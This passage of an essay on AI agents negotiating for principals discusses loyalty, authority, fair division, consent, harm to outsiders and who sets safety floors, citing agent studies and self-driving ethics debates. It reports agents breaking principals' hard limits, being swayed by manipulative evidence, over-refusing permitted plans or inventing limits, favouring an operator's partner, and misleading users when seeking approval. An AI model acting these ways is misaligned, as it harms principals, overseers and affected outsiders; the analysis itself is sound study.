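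*Loyal Agents* also tested whether agents could choose correctly for their principals after reading reliable evidence mixed with manipulative material, such as invented endorsements. Huang and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the reliable evidence supported it. Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 88% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. Qwen3-4B did so 54% of the time before training and 66% after. The trained models sometimes misjudged the reliable evidence too, so manipulation did not cause every error.

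These choices concerned finance, shopping and information, but a misleading test report from the shop's agent could defeat the clinic's 6% limit in the same way. A program that compared an estimate based on that report with 6% would also approve the plan. The check is only useful if the estimate comes from a source the counterparty can't alter.

Another difference is that breaking a safety limit can look beneficial to the principal. In the five-party game and the supply-chain study, an agent that went below the threshold made its principal worse off by the principal's own measure. Better arithmetic is enough to prevent that mistake, which may be why reasoning and capability helped so much. But five days of testing gives the clinic a gain of 3 while breaking its limit. An agent that is better at arithmetic will calculate that gain more accurately, but it will respect the limit only if it treats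 the instruction as binding. The flagship models' rate of 0.0% in Liang and Xu's study is therefore weak evidence that they would reject a forbidden plan that benefits their principal.

Models might also treat a safety limit more strictly than a budget, because developers train them to be careful about harm. This could reduce violations but increase refusals. Li and Shi attribute the behaviour of their most overcautious models to safety training, though they did not test the same models on ordinary requests without a counterparty. An overcautious agent might reject seven days of testing because of a 5% chance of an outage, even though the clinic allows 6%.

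The consequences of walking away also matter. When no price suited both sides in the consumer study, either agent could walk away without breaking its instructions, yet some still made a forbidden deal. In the update case, if there were no safe substitute, walking away would leave the security hole open for thirty days and break the shop's limit too. Agents that sometimes make forbidden deals when they have a permitted way out will probably be less predictable when they have none. The voting rule in the five-party game would add another problem, because four parties can impose a deal that the fifth's hard limit forbids.

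These experiments also provide little evidence about risk tolerance, since the agents mostly bargained over payoffs that were certain once they had agreed. The closest evidence is about patience. Liang and Xu stated in each prompt how much a round of delay would reduce the value of a deal, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the two sides split the gains. Agents evidently respond to a number that describes their principal's attitude. Turning an instruction such as "be cautious about outages" into consistent choices between lotteries is harder, and an agent could fail at it while obeying every hard limit.

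A more direct test could use the update case. Researchers could give two agents the same numbers in every run but describe the limits as budgets in some runs and as outage and intrusion risks in others. They could also vary whether the limits overlap and whether the fallback is safe. They could then count how often the agents accept forbidden plans, invent limits and refuse permitted plans in each version. This would separate the effect of what the limits are about from the effect of the conflict between them.

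## What makes an agreement acceptable

Agents can respect both principals' limits and still make a deal that one of the principals, or someone else, has good reason to reject. Five days of testing is easier to rule out because it breaks the clinic's limit on outages.

### Authority to agree

Suppose the clinic asks its agent to collect offers and report back, but the agent signs a contract for seven days instead. The contract respects both limits, but the clinic never authorized the agent to make that decision.

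The law has long dealt with this problem among people. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that a human agent's authority covers what the principal said and what the agent can reasonably understand the principal to want. An assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning may choose a $150 courier over cheaper ones. In a similar example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law*, the principal set a $100 limit, and an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the other $50. By the same reasoning, the clinic's agent could probably agree to install the update at 6 a.m. instead of noon. It could not accept a 7% chance of an outage, because nobody could reasonably read a 6% limit as permission for that.

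Human agents also owe their principals loyalty and care. An agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference. Other rules protect the counterparty. An agent who conceals the principal's identity becomes a party to the contract too, because the counterparty had no chance to judge whether the principal could pay.

Desai and Riedl think these rules identify the right problems but would not work if courts simply applied them to software, because a program, unlike a human agent, does not consent to the job or want to avoid lawsuits. They would rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. For example, the shop's system could reject any agreement from the clinic's agent for less than six days, whatever the agent had said in the talks. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users.

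Loyalty needs separate attention because an agent can be disloyal without exceeding its authority. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that telling users about such conflicts of interest is not enough, since users can't see the options an agent passed over. They want a legal duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as healthcare and finance. The duty can't fall on the software because it has no assets to pay damages with. They expect this to require new legislation.

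Genasci Smith and colleagues also want agents to carry credentials showing whom they act for, which company runs them and what they may agree to. The shop could then check the clinic's agent before relying on its signature. Without that check, the clinic might have to honour a deal it never authorised, because the law can hold a principal to a contract if the principal's own conduct made the agent appear to have authority. That rule protects a counterparty who acted in good faith, but it doesn't mean the clinic accepted the deal.

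### No better plan for everyone

Now suppose both agents have authority, and they agree to start tomorrow and test for six days. The hole stays open for seven days, which respects both limits, and the gains are 4 for the clinic and 5 for the shop. If they started today and tested for six and a half days, the gains would be 4.5 and 5.5, so the agreed plan leaves both sides worse off than they could have been.

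Taken literally, this test would reject almost every real agreement. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. With three colours, the groups achieved 59% of the gains available to a planner who knew everyone's values, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. A program written for the game did better, but its average never exceeded 80% in any version of the game. A fairer standard would accept an agreement if neither agent knew of a plan that was better for both sides, or could have found one with a reasonable search.

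### A fair share of the gains

The agents could also settle on eight days of testing, with the shop paying the clinic an amount worth 3.9 points to each side. The clinic would gain 9.9 points and the shop 0.1. This deal respects both limits, and no other plan is better for both sides, but the shop gains almost nothing. With payments allowed, all three main bargaining solutions would give each side 5 points.

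An exchange of equal amounts can also benefit one side much more than the other. People in the chip game tended to offer one chip for one chip. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips, worth 10 cents each to that player, for nine blue ones worth 30 cents each, and gained $1.80. If the other player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 35, that player gained only 45 cents. Agents that want to divide the gains fairly therefore have to compare what each side gains, not the amounts exchanged.

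The LLM agents in that study were more generous, sometimes offering five chips for one, and other LLM agents usually accepted. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent could exploit this generosity, but they did not test this, because each group contained only one kind of player. The models also date from 2024.

In Project Deal, an office market with 69 employees, Anthropic had unequal agents trade with each other. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then traded over Slack without consulting anyone, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. They had more than 500 items to sell and made 186 sales, worth just over $4,000 in total.

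That was one of four parallel markets. In the real one and one of the simulated ones, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees with Opus made about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

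The employees didn't seem to notice the gap between Opus's and Haiku's results. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Nobody lost money to a stronger model, because only the all-Opus market led to real exchanges. The employees were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gap might be larger between firms with more at stake.

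Consent can justify a bargain between unequal agents only if the disadvantaged side knows about its disadvantage. People are free to hire a better lawyer than their opponent's, and a clinic might sensibly use a cheap agent for small decisions and accept slightly worse terms. But someone who sees only a $38 sale can't tell that another agent would have got $65. Consent also doesn't show that the terms are fair, since a rational shop would accept a gain of 0.1 if its only alternative was 0.

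One way to check a deal is to imagine that the two sides swap agents and bargain again. If the clinic would get eight days with the stronger agent and six with the weaker one, the difference comes from the agents' bargaining ability rather than the risk of outages or intruders. That may not matter much for a bike, but in the update case the chance of an outage would be 4% or 6% depending on who had bought the better model. Principals can remove most of this effect by agreeing beforehand on a rule for dividing the gains, or by using the same model on both sides.

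### Approval that means something

Suppose the agents agree on seven days and each side gains 5, according to the utilities it gave its agent. The clinic chose −90 for an outage because it assumed an outage would last an hour. The shop's agent knows that it would last three days, but says nothing. If the clinic had known this, it would have chosen −190, and its gain from seven days would be 0. The clinic has therefore agreed to a 5% risk of an outage much longer than it expected. Two principals can also agree only because they hold incompatible beliefs about the risk, a problem called spurious unanimity.

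A principal's approval of the final plan may be weak evidence that the plan is acceptable to them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use AI help when they bargain. In groups of three, 243 people played the same chip game three times, with a different kind of help each time. An adviser proposed a move that the player could send, change or ignore. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline help on any turn.

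| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Offers made with its help | Change in the group's gains, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |

The last column compares these groups with people who had played without AI in an earlier experiment and achieved about 54% of the maximum. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect before the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, and none did afterward. The remaining 21% of players would choose no AI. People clearly preferred to make the final decision themselves, and there is some evidence that this reduced their groups' earnings.

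Zhu and colleagues suggest that players filtered out good offers. Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they changed it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Players with a coach kept their original decision to accept or refuse an offer 96% of the time, even when the coach disagreed.

The 71% could reflect careful agreement or clicking without much thought. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds to respond. A clinic manager with a few seconds between patients has similarly little time to decide.

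The study also suggests that unequal agents may be less of a problem in some settings. In games where a delegate was available, players who never used it to make offers gained somewhat more than people in the earlier experiment. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, and stronger players may have been the ones who chose to play alone. A capable agent may help everyone when there are many trades to discover, whereas in Project Deal a better price for the seller of a bike was a worse one for the buyer.

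Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent's decision takes effect unless the user objects within a set time. That seems reasonable when the agent is choosing between six, seven and eight days, all of which the clinic permits. A veto window would be a poor way to relax the 6% limit, because silence could mean the manager was asleep. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly want explicit consent for certain high-stakes actions, but not for everything an agent does.

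For approval to count, the principal needs to know what could go wrong, how likely it is and what will happen if it refuses. It also needs time to think and an acceptable fallback. If refusing would leave the security hole open for thirty days, the shop's approval is weak evidence that it finds the terms acceptable. The figures should come from a source other than the agent's summary, since LLM agents have misled users when asking for approval. A clinic could also test its procedure by occasionally submitting a mock plan with a 9% chance of an outage, which a manager who is actually reviewing the plans should reject.

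### People outside the deal

Now suppose both principals understand the risk, test for seven days and gain 5 points each. An outage would stop the clinic from reading its patients' medication lists, and some patients would get the wrong dose. The agents leave printed lists out of their agreement, though these would prevent most of the errors and take 0.5 points from each side.

If only the two principals count, the agents chose correctly, because gains of 5 each are better than 4.5 each. Agents looking for a plan that is better for both sides would even remove the printed lists from a plan that included them. The patients bear the risk but have no agent in the talks. The clinic's outage limit protects them somewhat, but it limits only how often the computers fail, not what happens to patients when they do.

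Requiring a justification that patients could accept is more reasonable than banning all risk to outsiders. Patients also suffer if intruders steal their records, so every length of testing exposes them to some risk. They could accept some chance of an outage because closing the security hole benefits them, but saving a small sum on printed lists doesn't benefit them at all. If an outage would cause ten wrong doses and the lists would prevent nine of them, then at a 5% chance of an outage, leaving the lists out causes an average of 0.45 more wrong doses per update.

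### What self-driving cars suggest about a common rule

Principals may also choose settings that are sensible for each of them but bad for everyone. In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller considered who should decide what a self-driving car does when it can't avoid killing someone. Each passenger could choose the car's "ethics setting", or the state could impose the same one on every car. Gogoll and Müller argued that letting passengers choose would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

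Suppose that in every such accident a car must sacrifice either its one passenger or three people on the road. Over some period, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being the passenger and a three-in-a-million chance of being among the three. The table shows one person's chance of dying, in millionths.

| This person's car | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
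|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1 | 4 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 3 |

A car that protects its passenger is always the safer choice for the individual, but if everyone chooses one, everyone's risk is three in a million instead of one in a million. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller concluded that the state should require all cars to minimise the harm to everyone affected.

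Bracanović rejects both selfish and compulsory settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means of saving the passenger, while a compulsory one lets the state use the passenger in the same way and takes a life-or-death moral decision away from individuals. In his view, a majority vote for a compulsory rule would not make it right. People might also live in fear of a system designed to sacrifice them, a harm that a count of deaths leaves out. Bracanović would build cars with no rule for choosing between lives. A German government commission on automated driving similarly held that nobody may offset one human life against another.

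A compulsory rule could backfire. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, cite surveys in which people approved of self-driving cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected them. If the law required cars to minimise deaths, many people might keep driving themselves, which could lead to more deaths than the rule prevented. They explore a dial that passengers could turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. They expect insurance to cost more at the egoistic end, so selfish passengers would pay something for the risk they impose.

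Gogoll and Müller's argument also depends on people being sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. If the chances were reversed, someone who is usually the lone passenger and rarely on foot would face a risk of three in a million under the common rule, but only one in a million if every car were selfish. That person may still have a duty to accept the rule, but accepting it would no longer be in their self-interest.

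The same reasoning applies to firms whose agents make deals that affect each other's customers. If ten clinics share software in various combinations, each may save money by leaving out precautions that mainly protect the others' patients. All ten could then have more accidents than any of them wanted, and a common requirement would help them all. But the patients never gain from the savings, so their protection can't depend on whether a rule also suits the clinics.

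### Who should set the minimum

A floor is a minimum level of protection that principals may not bargain away. Setting the floor by law has advantages when outsiders bear the risk. The law applies to every firm, so careful firms don't lose business to careless ones, and the people it protects have some say in it through politics. Principals can still be stricter.

But lawmakers can choose the wrong number. If a law capped the chance of an outage at 4%, the agents would have to test for eight days, the most the shop permits. If the cap were 3%, no testing period would satisfy both the law and the shop, and without a substitute the hole would stay open for thirty days. Requiring clinics to keep medication lists they can use without a computer would protect patients more directly and let the two sides decide how long to test.

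Laws may also leave the hardest cases open. Germany took the lead in regulating self-driving cars with its Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes its treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and the laws of several American states can also miss harm from an agent that works across many services, because they attach duties to predefined uses or areas of decision.

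AI developers can act faster, and they already set floors. Riedl and Desai note that a principal's authority never overrides the law, and that models with safety training often refuse harmful instructions. Such refusals help when two principals agree on something plainly dangerous to others, since neither has a reason to object. But people with enough skill and computing power can run models without this training. If developers' floors differ, firms may choose the most permissive agent, which recreates the problem that Gogoll and Müller described. Developers may also forbid more than the public would want because of their own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits.

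The case for letting principals decide is strongest when they bear the whole risk and understand it. If an outage would only close the shop for a day, a developer that thinks a 5% risk is too high has little reason to overrule the owner. When patients bear the risk, the two sides' agreement isn't enough, and a legal minimum has a better claim to set the limit than a developer's private policy. Developers still have good reason to refuse plans that are clearly illegal, or that are likely to injure people even if the law doesn't yet forbid them. They should publish in advance what they will refuse, because otherwise the shop could bargain for days over a plan that the clinic's agent could never sign.
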